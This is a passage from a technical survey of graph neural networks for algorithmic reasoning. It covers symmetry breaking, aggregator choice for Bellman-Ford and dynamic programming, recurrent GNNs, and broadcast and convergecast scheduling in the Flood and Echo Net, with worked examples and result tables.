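Port numbers are one way to add information. Each node numbers its own edges 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each message carries the port numbers at both ends of its edge. This lets a node distinguish some of the messages that the aggregator would otherwise mix together, but the nodes themselves may still be identical.

Take a ring of six in which port 1 always leads clockwise and port 2 anticlockwise. All six nodes receive the same messages and have to make the same choice. Three standard problems show the cost:

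- A maximum matching is the largest set of edges that share no node. The ring has one with three edges, but identical nodes must select all the edges or none, and selecting all of them is not allowed.
- A vertex cover contains at least one end of every edge. Three nodes are enough, but identical nodes must select all six.
- A dominating set contains or touches every node. Two nodes are enough, and again all six end up in the set.

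Sato and colleagues studied GNNs with consistent port numbers and a constant number of rounds. They proved that the best ratio to the optimum such a GNN can guarantee in general is $\Delta + 1$ for dominating sets and 2 for vertex covers, where $\Delta$ is the largest number of neighbours of any node. For matchings, it cannot guarantee any ratio.

The best ratio improves considerably if the nodes are also given a weak 2-colouring, in which every node has one of two colours and at least one neighbour of the other colour. The ratio then becomes $(\Delta+1)/2$ for both dominating sets and matchings. With a full 2-colouring, in which neighbours always have different colours, the matching can come as close to the optimum as desired. A broadcast can supply a weak 2-colouring on any connected graph with at least two nodes, by colouring each node according to whether its distance from the origin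 is odd or even. The broadcast takes as many rounds as there are hops to the farthest node, so the resulting algorithm does not run in a constant number of rounds.

Unique identifiers remove the symmetry completely, but they make training harder. A standard GNN is permutation equivariant, which means that renumbering the nodes reorders its outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. When identifiers are part of the input, renumbering can change the answers themselves. A larger graph may also contain identifiers that never occurred in training.

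In Loukas's cycle-detection experiment, networks given no node features, or only each node's number of neighbours, could not detect cycles even in the training set. Networks given fixed node identifiers solved the task, but all the graphs had the same set of nodes, so each node kept the same identifier from training to testing. When the identifiers changed from graph to graph, the networks failed to generalise.

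Averaging the output over all possible numberings, a method called relational pooling, restores the symmetry. A graph with 15 nodes already has about 1.3 trillion numberings, so Sato describes approximations such as averaging over a random sample. Replacing identifiers with random node features takes less computation. If 1,024 nodes each draw a random 32-bit number, the chance that any two match is about one in 8,000. The network then treats all numberings alike on average, but it has to learn to ignore the particular values, and the failure with changing identifiers suggests that this can be hard.

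### Marking the source node

Many algorithms need much less than a full set of identifiers. A broadcast, for example, needs only one special node. Proposition 5 of *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* shows that no standard message-passing network can approximate the shortest-path costs from a source to every other node unless the source is marked. Marking it is enough for suitable networks to do so.

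The first half is less surprising than it sounds, since the network has no information about which node is the source unless that node is marked. It is still a useful check on the input format, because tuning can't fix a task that the missing mark makes impossible.

Wittig and colleagues also measured the difference the mark makes. They trained networks with two or three layers to reproduce two or three steps of Bellman-Ford, then tested them on graphs of 64, 256 and 1,024 nodes. On 64-node random graphs with limited degree, the test error was 0.9725 without the mark and 0.0035 with it. At 1,024 nodes the errors were 0.9948 and 0.0030. The unmarked network also had a much higher training loss, as expected if it cannot represent the task. Because the test covers so few steps, it gives little evidence about information that has to travel a long way.

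Proposition 5 also covers the weight of a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all nodes, and marking a single node is not always enough to compute it. Suppose a hub connects to six outer nodes by edges of weight 2, and edges of weight 1 join the outer nodes into either one ring of six or two triangles. The minimum spanning tree has weight 7 with the ring and 8 with the triangles. Marking the hub does not help, because the hub already stands out and the outer nodes still look alike. Marking an outer node does separate the two graphs. Wittig and colleagues prove that a more powerful network, which tries every node as the marked one, can approximate the weight, but it takes much more computation to run. For a network built around one origin, the choice of origin can therefore determine whether the task is possible.

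Counting the nodes of a connected graph requires marking one node as the origin but doesn't require identifiers, provided the update rule handles ties. In a ring of four, the node opposite the origin has two neighbours that are equally close to the origin. If it sends a count of 1 to both, it is counted twice and the origin's total is five. Sending half to each gives the correct total of four.

### Repeating the update for longer

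A recurrent GNN applies the same layer until some condition tells it to stop, so there is no fixed limit on how far information can travel. *Halting Recurrent GNNs and the Graded μ-Calculus* (Bollen, Van den Bussche and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this adds, using a logic for properties of nodes. Formulas in the graded μ-calculus can count neighbours, as in "at least three neighbours have property $p$", and can refer to themselves. For example, flooding computes the set of nodes that can reach a marked node, which can be defined as the smallest set that contains the marked nodes and every node with a neighbour in the set.

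Bollen and colleagues prove that an ordinary sum-aggregating recurrent GNN can compute every property in this logic without being given the graph's size. Stopping is difficult because a node cannot detect locally that nothing more will arrive. Their network halts when a particular value is positive at every node simultaneously, which happens within a number of rounds polynomial in the graph's size. Something outside the message passing has to check this condition across all the nodes. In a distributed system, a convergecast can do this by reporting back to the origin.

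However many rounds these networks run, they give the same output to nodes that the 1-WL test colours alike. Bollen and colleagues also describe a result by Rosenbluth and Grohe, which shows that a recurrent GNN that receives the graph's size can compute any computable function that gives nodes of the same 1-WL colour the same output.

A network that aggregates with max or min cannot count. *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Set-Based Aggregation* (Bonet, 2026) identifies a class of such networks that compute exactly the reachability properties, such as "some path leads to a marked node", the safety properties, such as "every path stays within the permitted nodes", and logical combinations of the two. These networks cannot nest one kind inside the other, as in "some path leads to a node from which an endless path stays within the permitted nodes", because that would require a signal that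 the inner computation had finished. Flooding falls within this class, but shortest distances do not, because Bonet's exact result assumes a finite set of possible final values and distances can grow without limit.

In *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks and Arithmetic Circuits*, Barlag, Holzapfel and colleagues (2026) allow almost any message function. They show that, under some technical restrictions, recurrent GNNs can simulate circuits that have memory and use addition and multiplication gates, and vice versa. Any limit proved for such circuits therefore also applies to the networks. For now, this result is more useful to theorists than to someone choosing a design.

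### What one step of 1-WL costs

Researchers often describe a GNN as being "as powerful as 1-WL" without saying how much computation and communication this takes. In *How Hard Is It for Message-Passing GNNs to Simulate One Step* (2024), Cui, Guo and colleagues calculate the resources needed for a single 1-WL step when message size is limited. The step can require coordination across the whole graph. Each node needs only its neighbours' colours as input, but the new colours must come from a limited set, and any two nodes, however far apart, must get the same new colour exactly when their current colours and their neighbours' colours match.

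For a network that may never make a mistake, the required depth in the worst case is

$$d = \Omega\!\left(D + \frac{m}{wp}\right)$$

where $D$ is the diameter, $m$ the number of edges and $\Omega$ means "at least of this order". With a million edges, messages of 64 numbers and 32 bits per number, the second term is about 490 rounds, again ignoring constants.

A convergecast followed by a broadcast nearly matches this bound. A marked root collects a description of every node's situation, removes duplicates, numbers the remaining descriptions and sends the list back. This method needs both the marked root and port numbers, and Cui and colleagues leave open whether an anonymous network could do equally well.

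The step needs far fewer resources if a small risk of error is acceptable. Each node can compute its new colour with a randomly chosen hash function, and one round is enough if the set of colours is large. For 1,000 nodes and a 1% risk of failure, 150 million colours suffice, and each takes 28 bits. If the number of colours is only proportional to the number of nodes, a constant number of rounds with such short messages is not enough. Most learned networks can tolerate a rare collision, so the higher requirements matter mainly for designs that must be exact.

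### A checklist before training

1. **Distance.** Find how many hops away the farthest node is whose input can affect an answer, and allow at least that many rounds. A broadcast followed by a convergecast needs twice as many, because the information has to travel out and back.
2. **Width.** Write down what a node must store and send in each round, and count the bits. Then look for a CONGEST lower bound for the task. If the planned width is at most $(b - \log_2 n)/p$ and the planned depth is below the bound, make the network wider or deeper, or settle for an easier version of the task.
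3. **Symmetry.** Run 1-WL on a few small, regular graphs with the planned input features. If two nodes need different answers but end up with the same colour, add information. Try marking the source first, then port numbers or a 2-colouring, and use unique identifiers only if nothing else works, because they are the hardest to carry over to new graphs.

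## Matching the node update to one step of the algorithm

Once a network can in principle compute the task, the designer has to choose what happens inside a single round. Bellman-Ford is the standard case, because one iteration of the algorithm has almost the same form as one round of a GNN. The algorithm stores a distance $d_u$ at every node $u$, which starts at 0 for the source and at infinity for all other nodes. With $w_{vu}$ for the length of the edge from $v$ to $u$, each iteration computes

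$$d_u \leftarrow \min\Big(d_u,\ \min_{v \in N(u)} \big(d_v + w_{vu}\big)\Big)$$

A GNN that aggregates with a minimum computes

$$h_u^{(k)} = \min_{v \in N(u)} \text{MLP}^{(k)}\big(h_u^{(k-1)},\, h_v^{(k-1)},\, w_{vu}\big)$$

The two agree if the message is the neighbour's distance plus the edge length, the aggregator is the minimum, and the update is the identity, so the node adopts the result unchanged. The node's own old distance appears in the first formula but not among the neighbours' messages. Dudzik and Veličković (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, treat it as a message along an edge of length 0 from the node to itself.

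### A run on four nodes

An example graph has a source $s$, two middle nodes $a$ and $b$, and a target $t$. Its edges are $s$–$a$ with length 2, $s$–$b$ with length 5, $a$–$b$ with length 1, and $b$–$t$ with length 3.

| | $s$ | $a$ | $b$ | $t$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| After round 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | ∞ |
| After round 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| After round 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

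In round 2, $b$ switches to the shorter route through $a$, while $t$ still uses $b$'s old distance of 5 and gets 8. $t$ uses $b$'s new distance in round 3. After $k$ rounds, every node holds the length of the shortest route that uses at most $k$ edges.

Without the edges from each node to itself, the source's distance wrongly changes from 0 to infinity in round 1, because both of its neighbours hold infinity at the start. In round 2 the distance at $a$ rises from 2 to 6, because the only route to $a$ with exactly two edges goes through $b$.

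A network also needs a finite number in place of infinity. Veličković and colleagues used the length of the longest shortest path in the graph plus 1, which is 7 in this example. A strict minimum would then leave $t$ at 7 instead of 8 after round 2, but the final distances would still be correct.

Many papers use a maximum instead of a minimum. The choice hardly matters, because the smallest of several numbers is minus the largest of their negatives, and a linear message function can supply the minus signs.

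### What the network has to learn with a minimum and with a sum

With the minimum built in, the MLP only has to add two numbers. Distances and lengths are not negative here, so a single ReLU unit with a weight of 1 on each input computes the sum exactly, for numbers of any size.

With a sum in place of the minimum, the MLPs have to produce the minimum themselves. Xu and colleagues point to smooth approximations for this purpose, which for a minimum take the form

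$$\min_v x_v \approx -\log \sum_v e^{-x_v}$$

One MLP would learn the exponential and another the logarithm. For candidates of 3 and 5, the formula gives 2.87, which is tolerably close to the true minimum of 3. For a hundred neighbours with a candidate of 3 each, it gives about −1.6. The network could learn to correct such errors at the sizes it trains on, but the correction may fail on larger graphs, where nodes can have more neighbours.

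Longer distances cause a second problem. In the paper *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), Xu and co-authors prove that a two-layer ReLU network $f$ becomes linear along every line from the origin. For any direction $v$ and any step $h > 0$, as $t$ grows,

$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \to \beta_v h$$

where $\beta_v$ is a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, but ordinary networks behaved the same way in experiments. Straight lines fitted their predictions almost perfectly just outside the training range. These networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots. Suppose the inner MLP has learned $e^{-x}$ for distances up to 10 and continues along its tangent from there. It reaches zero at 11 and is negative beyond, where the logarithm no longer makes sense.

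A linear target avoids this if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. The network then converges to the correct linear function everywhere as the number of examples grows. Shortest-path data do not meet this condition, because distances and lengths are never negative. The test inputs are not negative either, so errors in the missing directions may not affect the results, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

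Xu and co-authors propose a hypothesis for GNNs called linear algorithmic alignment. It holds that if every MLP in a network only has to learn a linear function, then some training set from a limited range is enough for gradient descent to learn the target over the whole range, to within any chosen error.

They prove the hypothesis only for a much simpler task, which is to find the largest number of neighbours of any node in a graph. The network has one round and takes a maximum in its readout, and all nodes have the same features. The condition on the training set uses four numbers for each graph $G_i$:

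$$\big(g(G_i),\; g'(G_i),\; g(G_i)\,N_i^{\max},\; g'(G_i)\,N_i^{\min}\big)$$

Here $g$ and $g'$ are the largest and smallest degrees, and $N_i^{\max}$ and $N_i^{\min}$ count the nodes that have them. These vectors must span four-dimensional space. Four well-chosen graphs can be enough. A training set made only of rings, or only of ladders, cannot meet this condition, however large it is. They prove that a GNN with sums in both the aggregation and the readout does not extrapolate well on this task. For shortest paths, their evidence is experimental. GNNs with minimums had lower errors than GNNs with sums on graphs with unfamiliar sizes, structures and edge lengths.

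Even a linear message function can be slightly wrong, and the error compounds with each round. Suppose the learned weight on the neighbour's distance is 1.01 instead of 1. On a row of 20 nodes joined by edges of length 1, the network computes the distance to the far end as 20.8 instead of 19. On a row of 100 nodes, it computes 168 instead of 99. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) trains a minimum-aggregating GNN with an added penalty on nonzero parameters, which suits this step because its exact version needs few of them.

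If no aggregator supplies the right nonlinear operation, the designer can put it in the input. Xu and co-authors did this for bodies moving under gravity by precomputing a term for the pull between each pair and giving it to the network as an edge feature. The MLPs then had to learn only linear functions, and predictions for unfamiliar masses and distances improved.

### The 2019 experiments

Veličković and colleagues had chosen the maximum for a less formal reason. Graph algorithms mostly make discrete choices among neighbours, such as which edge to take, and taking a maximum similarly selects among its inputs instead of blending them as a mean does.

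The encoder and decoder are linear, so the processor does most of the computation. Each node has a vector of 32 numbers, and a separate termination network uses these vectors and their average to predict whether the algorithm has finished. One processor simultaneously learned breadth-first search, which marks the nodes reachable from the source, and Bellman-Ford.

One experiment compared three aggregators with a graph attention network, which sums the neighbours using learned weights, and an LSTM. The LSTM, a recurrent network for sequences, received the graph as a list of edges. All the models were trained on 20-node graphs.

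| Design | Previous node correct, 20 nodes | Previous node correct, 100 nodes | Mean squared error of distances, 100 nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 96.8% | 88.8% | 0.238 |
| Mean | 93.2% | 43.9% | 91.6 |
| Sum | 80.5% | 37.3% | infinite |
| Attention | 60.4% | 44.9% | 183.6 |
| LSTM | 47.0% | 27.3% | 74.4 |

The sum-aggregating network's messages grew uncontrollably on the larger graphs. The max-aggregating network did much better, but it did not produce an exact algorithm. Its accuracy fell to 76.5% at 500 nodes and 67.7% at 1,500. When trained on 100-node graphs, it reached 96.3% at 1,000 nodes, so part of the earlier loss came from training on smaller graphs.

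Training on breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford together improved accuracy considerably. The max network trained without breadth-first search had an accuracy of 78.3% on 20-node graphs and 81.1% on 100-node graphs. Training on breadth-first search first and Bellman-Ford afterwards gave 83.2% on 100-node graphs, which was also worse than training on both at once.

Veličković and colleagues explain the gain with information theory. If the outputs of two algorithms share information that the input does not already provide, knowing one output reduces the uncertainty about the other. That premise cannot hold for deterministic algorithms, because the graph and the source fully determine both outputs. The benefit is more likely computational. Reachability separates real distances from the placeholders for infinity, which the network would otherwise have to recognise by their size.

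### What later work found about aggregators

The maximum became the usual choice. *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner* (Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) used it in a single processor that learned thirty textbook algorithms, from sorting to geometry.

*Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (2023) criticises max aggregation for discarding messages that are very close to the largest, and blames this for errors in choosing between paths of similar length in Bellman-Ford. Discarding the second-largest message is harmless in an exact algorithm, but learned messages contain small errors, so the second-largest may be the one that should have been selected. The paper proposes using a softmax instead, a weighted average that gives exponentially more weight to larger messages. A temperature controls how sharply the weights favour the largest.

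A softmax adapted to approximate a minimum becomes less accurate as a node's neighbourhood grows. At temperature 1, it turns candidates of 3 and 5 into 3.24, but it turns one candidate of 3 and a hundred of 5 into 4.86, so the shortest route has almost no influence. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, measured the effect on a task where the network has to find the item with the highest priority. A network trained on at most 16 items with a soft count of rivals fell to 42% accuracy at 4,096 items. When Mohsenvand replaced the soft count with a hard one and left the weights alone, accuracy was at least 99.96% at every size, which shows that the network had learned the right comparisons and the soft aggregation caused the errors.

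This supports hard aggregation on large inputs, but Mohsenvand also finds that a maximum solves only part of the problem, because it still passes on a learned, continuous score. Such scores may not separate close candidates, and they drift when a network carries them through many rounds. Mohsenvand's design instead passes on only yes-or-no comparisons between counts, and rebuilds its state each round from these comparisons and the input.

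Taking the maximum of a node's incoming messages discards how many there were, so it is also the wrong choice when that number matters. For this reason, *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025), which trains GNNs for graph problems partly by reinforcement learning, also tries sums on tasks where all nodes start with identical features.

Adding a sum that the algorithm's step does not need can make a network less accurate. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, trained networks on breadth-first search with graphs of up to 16 nodes. Each node received the maximum of its neighbours' "reached" marks, which is all the algorithm requires, and averages of other vectors from its neighbours. All 23 training runs gave perfect results on long chains of dense clusters. With sums in place of the averages, only 8 of 23 did. Larger neighbourhoods produce sums outside the range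 of the training data, while averages stay closer to it.

The choice therefore follows from the step:

| Step | Message | Aggregator | Update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flooding | Sender's mark, 0 or 1 | Max | Keep the larger of old and new |
| Bellman-Ford | Sender's distance plus edge length | Min | Identity, with an edge to itself |
| Counting by convergecast | Sender's total | Sum | Add 1 |

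A network that runs a broadcast followed by a convergecast may need two aggregators, a maximum for the broadcast and a sum for the convergecast.

### Dynamic programming as message passing

Bellman-Ford is one example of dynamic programming. Dudzik and Veličković divide every such algorithm into three operations. It expands a problem into the subproblems it depends on, scores each subproblem's answer, and recombines the scores:

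$$\text{dp}[x] \leftarrow \text{recombine}\big(\text{score}(\text{dp}[y], \text{dp}[x])\ \text{for}\ y\ \text{in}\ \text{expand}(x)\big)$$

If each subproblem is a node, the expansion defines the edges, and the scoring and recombination correspond to the message function and aggregator, respectively. In Bellman-Ford, the subproblems are the nodes of the input graph.

Neural networks multiply and add, whereas Bellman-Ford adds and takes minimums. Dudzik and Veličković describe both with one template, which copies node values onto the edges, combines the values that meet on each edge, and then combines the results that arrive at each node. The template gives the usual neural operations when it uses multiplication and addition, and Bellman-Ford when it uses addition and minimum. A designer can use it to see which operation belongs in which place, but it does not prove that training will find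 the algorithm. Numeroso proves that networks built on addition and minimum can approximate some minimum-based dynamic programmes as closely as desired. This result also concerns what the networks can represent, rather than what training will find.

The 0-1 knapsack problem, one of the dynamic programmes covered in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, shows what to do when the input is not a graph. Given items with weights and values, the task is to choose the most valuable selection that stays within a weight limit, taking each item at most once. To turn it into a shortest-path problem, make a node $(i, c)$ for every situation in which the first $i$ items have been dealt with and the chosen ones weigh $c$. Two edges leave each node:

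- Skipping the next item leads to $(i+1, c)$, with length 0.
- Taking it leads to $(i+1, c + \text{weight})$, with length minus its value, if the limit allows.

The lengths can be negative, but the graph has no cycles, so Bellman-Ford still works.

Suppose the limit is 5 and the items have weights 2, 3 and 4 and values 3, 4 and 5. The shortest route takes the first item, which leads from $(0,0)$ to $(1,2)$ at distance −3, then the second, which leads to $(2,5)$ at distance −7, and skips the third. The best value is therefore 7. The GNN needs three rounds, one per item, and uses the same message function as before.

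The drawback is the size of the graph. With $n$ items and a whole-number limit $C$, it has up to $(n+1)(C+1)$ nodes, which is 24 in the example but about 21 million for twenty items and a limit of a million. A graph with one node per item would be far smaller, but, as with subset sum, a GNN running on it would not match the algorithm.

### Steps that do not fit one round

Depth-first search follows one route as far as it can, then backs up and tries the next unvisited neighbour, so only one node is active at a time. Flooding from a hub with 99 neighbours takes one round, while depth-first search makes 198 moves, out and back along every edge. A GNN that imitates depth-first search sends messages across the whole graph every round and uses almost none of them, and its vectors have to stay accurate through all those rounds. In Mohsenvand's experiments with a continuous state, the margin between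 the right parent node and a wrong one shrank as the search went deeper, until the network chose wrongly. The version that rebuilt its state every round was exact on all test graphs of 64, 96 and 128 nodes, but it still needed more rounds on larger graphs.

Sorting fits badly for a different reason. Many sorting algorithms depend on positions in the input list, but a standard aggregator ignores the order of its messages. In *Recurrent Aggregators in Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Xu and Veličković (2024) replaced the maximum with an LSTM that reads the messages in list order. This ordered aggregator is useful for lists but a poor default for graphs. It raised accuracy on heapsort from 49% to 93%, but lowered the average over all thirty tasks in the benchmark from 80% to 76%. On four tasks the network ran out of memory, and Xu and Veličković had to use a simpler base model.

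A neural network that sorts can also produce an invalid output. If it chooses each item's predecessor independently, it may choose the same one for two items. Ibarz and colleagues found that this often happened on longer lists. Their decoder uses the Sinkhorn operator, which repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of a table of scores until each adds up to 1. This pushes the network towards a valid ordering.

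Some algorithms keep their state on pairs of nodes. Floyd-Warshall, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs, tests every node $k$ as a stop between $a$ and $b$:

$$d_{ab} \leftarrow \min\big(d_{ab},\ d_{ak} + d_{kb}\big)$$

A Floyd-Warshall step involves three nodes, so messages between two nodes cannot carry it out directly. Dudzik and Veličković added triplet messages, one for every combination of three nodes, and aggregated them into a vector for each pair. In their larger comparison, average accuracy rose from 35% to 39% on algorithms of this kind, and by less on the others. But matching the structure was far from sufficient for Floyd-Warshall itself, where accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 9.0% in a smaller experiment.

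The information a node needs can be far away in the graph, and one remedy is to add pointers. In *Pointer Graph Networks* (Veličković, Buesing and colleagues, 2020), each node chooses one other node to point to, and messages also travel along these pointers. The network learned to maintain data structures that record which nodes are connected, and it generalised to inputs five times larger than those in training. The training data must include the correct pointers, so the data structure has to be known in advance.

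Prim's algorithm builds a minimum spanning tree by repeatedly adding the node with the lightest connection to the tree, which requires comparing candidates across the whole graph. In the 2019 experiments, the max network chose the correct next node 88% of the time on 20-node graphs and 41% of the time on 100-node graphs. Ibarz and colleagues connect every node to every other, so this comparison takes one round. Using a global node joined to all the others requires less computation, and that node can take the minimum over the whole graph and send it back in two rounds.

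For a graph of 1,000 nodes and 3,000 edges, where ordinary message passing sends 6,000 messages per round, these repairs add roughly the following:

| Repair | Additional messages per round |
| --- | --- |
| One pointer per node | 1,000 |
| Global node | 2,000 |
| All pairs connected | 1 million |
| Triplet messages | 1 billion |

The global node needs few messages, but everything it collects has to fit into one vector. It also puts any two nodes within two hops of each other, so distance in the graph no longer determines when information arrives. A convergecast followed by a broadcast can find the same minimum using only the graph's own edges, in as many rounds as a message takes to reach the farthest node and return.

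## Scheduling messages as a broadcast and a convergecast

The aggregator and the update function determine what a node does with its messages, while the schedule determines which nodes send messages and when. Scheduling messages as a broadcast and a convergecast avoids most of the messages that the standard schedule wastes. The Flood and Echo Net of Mathys and colleagues uses this approach with learned functions.

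### Flooding and the tree it builds

In flooding, each node forwards only the first copy of the message it receives, and need not return it to the neighbour that sent it. The origin then sends one message per neighbour, and every other node sends one fewer than it has neighbours, for a total of $2m - (n-1)$ messages in a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges. The lecture notes *Tree Algorithms* show that any broadcast needs at least $m$ messages if the nodes don't know the network's layout, since an edge that carries no message could lead to an undiscovered part of the network. If the nodes already know a tree that connects them all, $n-1$ messages are enough.

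Flooding builds a spanning tree, which connects all the nodes without a cycle. The tree forms because every node except the origin has exactly one parent, the neighbor that sent it the first copy of the message, and following the parent links from any node leads back to the origin. In lockstep rounds, this route is also a shortest route.

If messages travel at different speeds, the tree can be much deeper. Aspnes gives an example in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, a wheel whose hub is linked to every node on the rim. Suppose the rim has 99 nodes and its links are very fast during the flood. The message then travels along the rim before the hub's slower copies arrive, and the tree becomes a single chain of 99 links. If the rim links later slow to one time unit each, collecting information along the chain takes 99 time units, although no two nodes are more than two hops apart. A GNN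 avoids this problem because its software runs the steps in a fixed order.

### Convergecast and Chang's echo algorithm

In a convergecast, each node except the origin sends one report to its parent, so it takes $n-1$ messages, and the number of rounds equals the depth of the tree. It can give the origin a sum, a count or the largest identifier in the network, or confirm that every node has finished a task.

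Each node has to wait for reports from its children, the neighbours that recorded it as their parent, so it must know which neighbours these are. *Echo Algorithms* (Chang, 1982) solves this by making every outgoing message, called an explorer, produce a reply, called an echo.

1. The origin sends an explorer along each of its edges.
2. When a node receives its first explorer, it marks that edge and sends explorers along all its other edges. If several arrive together, it picks one of them as the first.
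3. An explorer that reaches an already visited node, or a node with no other edges, turns back as an echo.
4. Once a node has an echo for every explorer it sent, it combines their contents and sends an echo along its marked edge. The procedure ends when the origin has all its echoes.

No node needs a clock, a map or the size of the network. Each edge of the tree carries one explorer and one echo. Every other edge carries an explorer and an echo in each direction, so the total is $4m - 2(n-1)$ messages, which is below Chang's stated bound of $4m$. The order in which messages arrive does not change this total. If all links are about equally fast, the time taken is at most twice the diameter.

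Chang uses the algorithm to collect a list of all the nodes' names. In the first version, every explorer that turns back brings the name of the node where it turned, so some names arrive repeatedly and the receiving nodes delete the duplicates. Chang then has explorers that turn back at visited nodes return with an empty list, so each name travels to the origin by only one route. This change only saves work when the nodes collect lists, but it is essential when they compute sums, because a node cannot remove a duplicate from a total.

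### One phase of the Flood and Echo Net

Mathys and colleagues, in work later titled *Rethinking Message Passing for Algorithmic Alignment*, first compute the distance $d(v)$ in hops from the origin to every node $v$. Each neighbour of a node is one hop nearer to the origin, equally far from it, or one hop farther away, and the schedule treats these cases separately.

An encoder first turns the inputs into node vectors. One phase then runs as follows:

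1. The origin sends to its neighbours, which update their vectors and exchange messages with each other wherever an edge joins them.
2. The nodes at distance 1 send to their neighbours at distance 2, which update and exchange messages in the same way. This continues until the wave reaches the farthest nodes.
3. The direction then reverses. The farthest nodes exchange messages with each other and send to their neighbours one hop nearer, which update, exchange messages and send inward in turn.
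4. When the wave is back at the origin, all nodes update their vectors once more.

The network repeats this for a chosen number of phases, and a decoder turns the final vectors into answers. In the outward pass, node $v$ computes

$$f_v = \text{AGGREGATE}\big(\{\{\,x_u : u \in N(v),\ d(u) = d(v) - 1\,\}\}\big)$$

$$x_v \leftarrow \text{UPDATE}\big(x_v, f_v\big)$$

The condition becomes $d(u) = d(v)$ for the exchanges between equally distant nodes, and $d(u) = d(v) + 1$ for the reverse pass. A node with no neighbours that meet the condition keeps its vector. (The paper's appendix swaps the names of the two reverse updates, but its pseudocode uses the order given here.) The outward pass, the reverse pass and the two exchanges have separate functions. Each function is the same at every distance, so the network can run on a graph of any depth.

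The design fixes only the schedule, so it works with any message-passing function. For their simpler tasks, Mathys and colleagues used vectors of 32 numbers, summed the incoming messages and updated the nodes with a gated recurrent unit, a small network that controls how much of the old vector to keep. They left the update in step 4 out of their code because it made no significant difference.

A standard GNN could in principle produce the same wave, but each node would have to ignore its neighbours before the wave arrived and after it had passed. Mathys and colleagues consider this very hard to learn. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi found this kind of failure in 6 of 23 networks trained in the usual way on breadth-first search. Those 6 reproduced every training hint but marked nodes as reached too early on deep, dense graphs.

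### Why one phase may not be enough

A single phase carries information from the origin to every node and from every node to the origin. If two other nodes lie on different branches, information from one reaches the other only in the next broadcast. Two phases are therefore enough to carry information between any pair of nodes, as long as the vectors are large enough to hold it.

An algorithm may need more phases than that, because its information may have to change direction several times. One example is finding shortest paths with edge lengths, where each node keeps the smallest total length it has found, as in Bellman-Ford. Suppose the source $s$ is the origin, the edges $s$–$a$, $a$–$c$, $c$–$b$ and $b$–$t$ have length 1, and the edge $s$–$b$ has length 10. Then $a$ and $b$ are 1 hop from $s$, and $c$ and $t$ are 2 hops from it.

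| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $t$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the first broadcast | 1 | 10 | 2 | 11 |
| After the first convergecast | 1 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| After the second broadcast | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The shortest route to $t$ runs outward from $s$ to $c$, inward to $b$ and outward again to $t$. The first phase carries the improved distance as far as $b$, and the second broadcast carries it on to $t$. Each further turn from inward to outward requires another phase. This fits what Mathys and colleagues observed, that extra phases improved their results on Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, but it doesn't show that the trained network works this way.

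### Choosing the origin

Mathys and colleagues choose the origin in three ways. In the fixed mode, the origin is a node that already has a special role in the task, such as the source in a shortest-path problem. In the random mode, every node is equally likely to be the origin. In the all-nodes mode, the network runs once with each node as the origin and keeps only the origin's vector from each run.

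The choice can determine whether one phase is enough. In their prefix sum task, the nodes form a row, each node holds a random bit, and the left end is marked. Each node must report whether the sum of the bits from the left end through its own is odd or even. If any of those bits is missing, the node can only guess, because the missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

With the left end as origin, the broadcast can pass the running result along the row, and one phase solves the task. Now suppose the origin is the 40th of 100 nodes. The convergecast brings the bits on the left up to node 40, so the first 40 nodes can answer correctly. The other 60 receive nothing from the left of the origin in this phase and guess right half the time. On average 70 nodes are right. For an origin at position $i > 1$ in a row of $n$ nodes, the expected number is

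$$i + \frac{n-i}{2} = \frac{n+i}{2}$$

The best possible accuracy on 100 nodes is 75.75%, averaged over all positions and counting the left end as a complete success. The trained network came within half a percentage point of that. Running it from five random origins and averaging the vectors raises the limit to 92.39%. A second phase removes the limit, because its broadcast can carry the missing result to the right.

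For tasks in their larger benchmark that have no natural origin, Mathys and colleagues start from the node numbered 0. The numbering is arbitrary, so renumbering the nodes of the same graph can change the answer. The all-nodes mode avoids this, but it increases both messages and steps by a factor of $n$.

### Why a plain sum can be wrong

The classical convergecast sends each node's value to one parent. In the reverse pass of the Flood and Echo Net, a node sends its value to all its neighbours nearer the origin, so a plain sum can count that value more than once, as in the earlier count of a four-node ring. The following example, derived from the update rule rather than from an experiment, extends that one to other values and aggregators.

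Take a ring of four nodes, $a$–$b$–$d$–$c$ and back to $a$, with values $a=1$, $b=2$, $c=3$ and $d=4$. The origin is $a$, so $b$ and $c$ are one hop away and $d$ is two hops away. Suppose each node combines its own value with whatever it receives and passes the result toward $a$.

| Rule | $d$ sends to $b$ and $c$ | $b$ then holds | $c$ then holds | Result at $a$ | Correct result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
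| Plain sum | 4 each | 6 | 7 | 14 | 10 |
| Sum, with $d$ splitting its value | 2 each | 4 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Maximum | 4 each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Minimum | 4 each | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The duplicate raises the plain sum by 4 but does not affect the maximum or the minimum. In general, a plain sum counts each node once for every shortest path between it and the origin, and the number of such paths can grow very quickly. On a 10-by-10 grid with the origin in a corner, 48,620 shortest paths connect the origin to the opposite corner. If every node contributes a 1, the origin's total is 184,755 instead of 100. A network trained on small grids might learn to correct for the error at those sizes, but the correction would be far too small for this grid.

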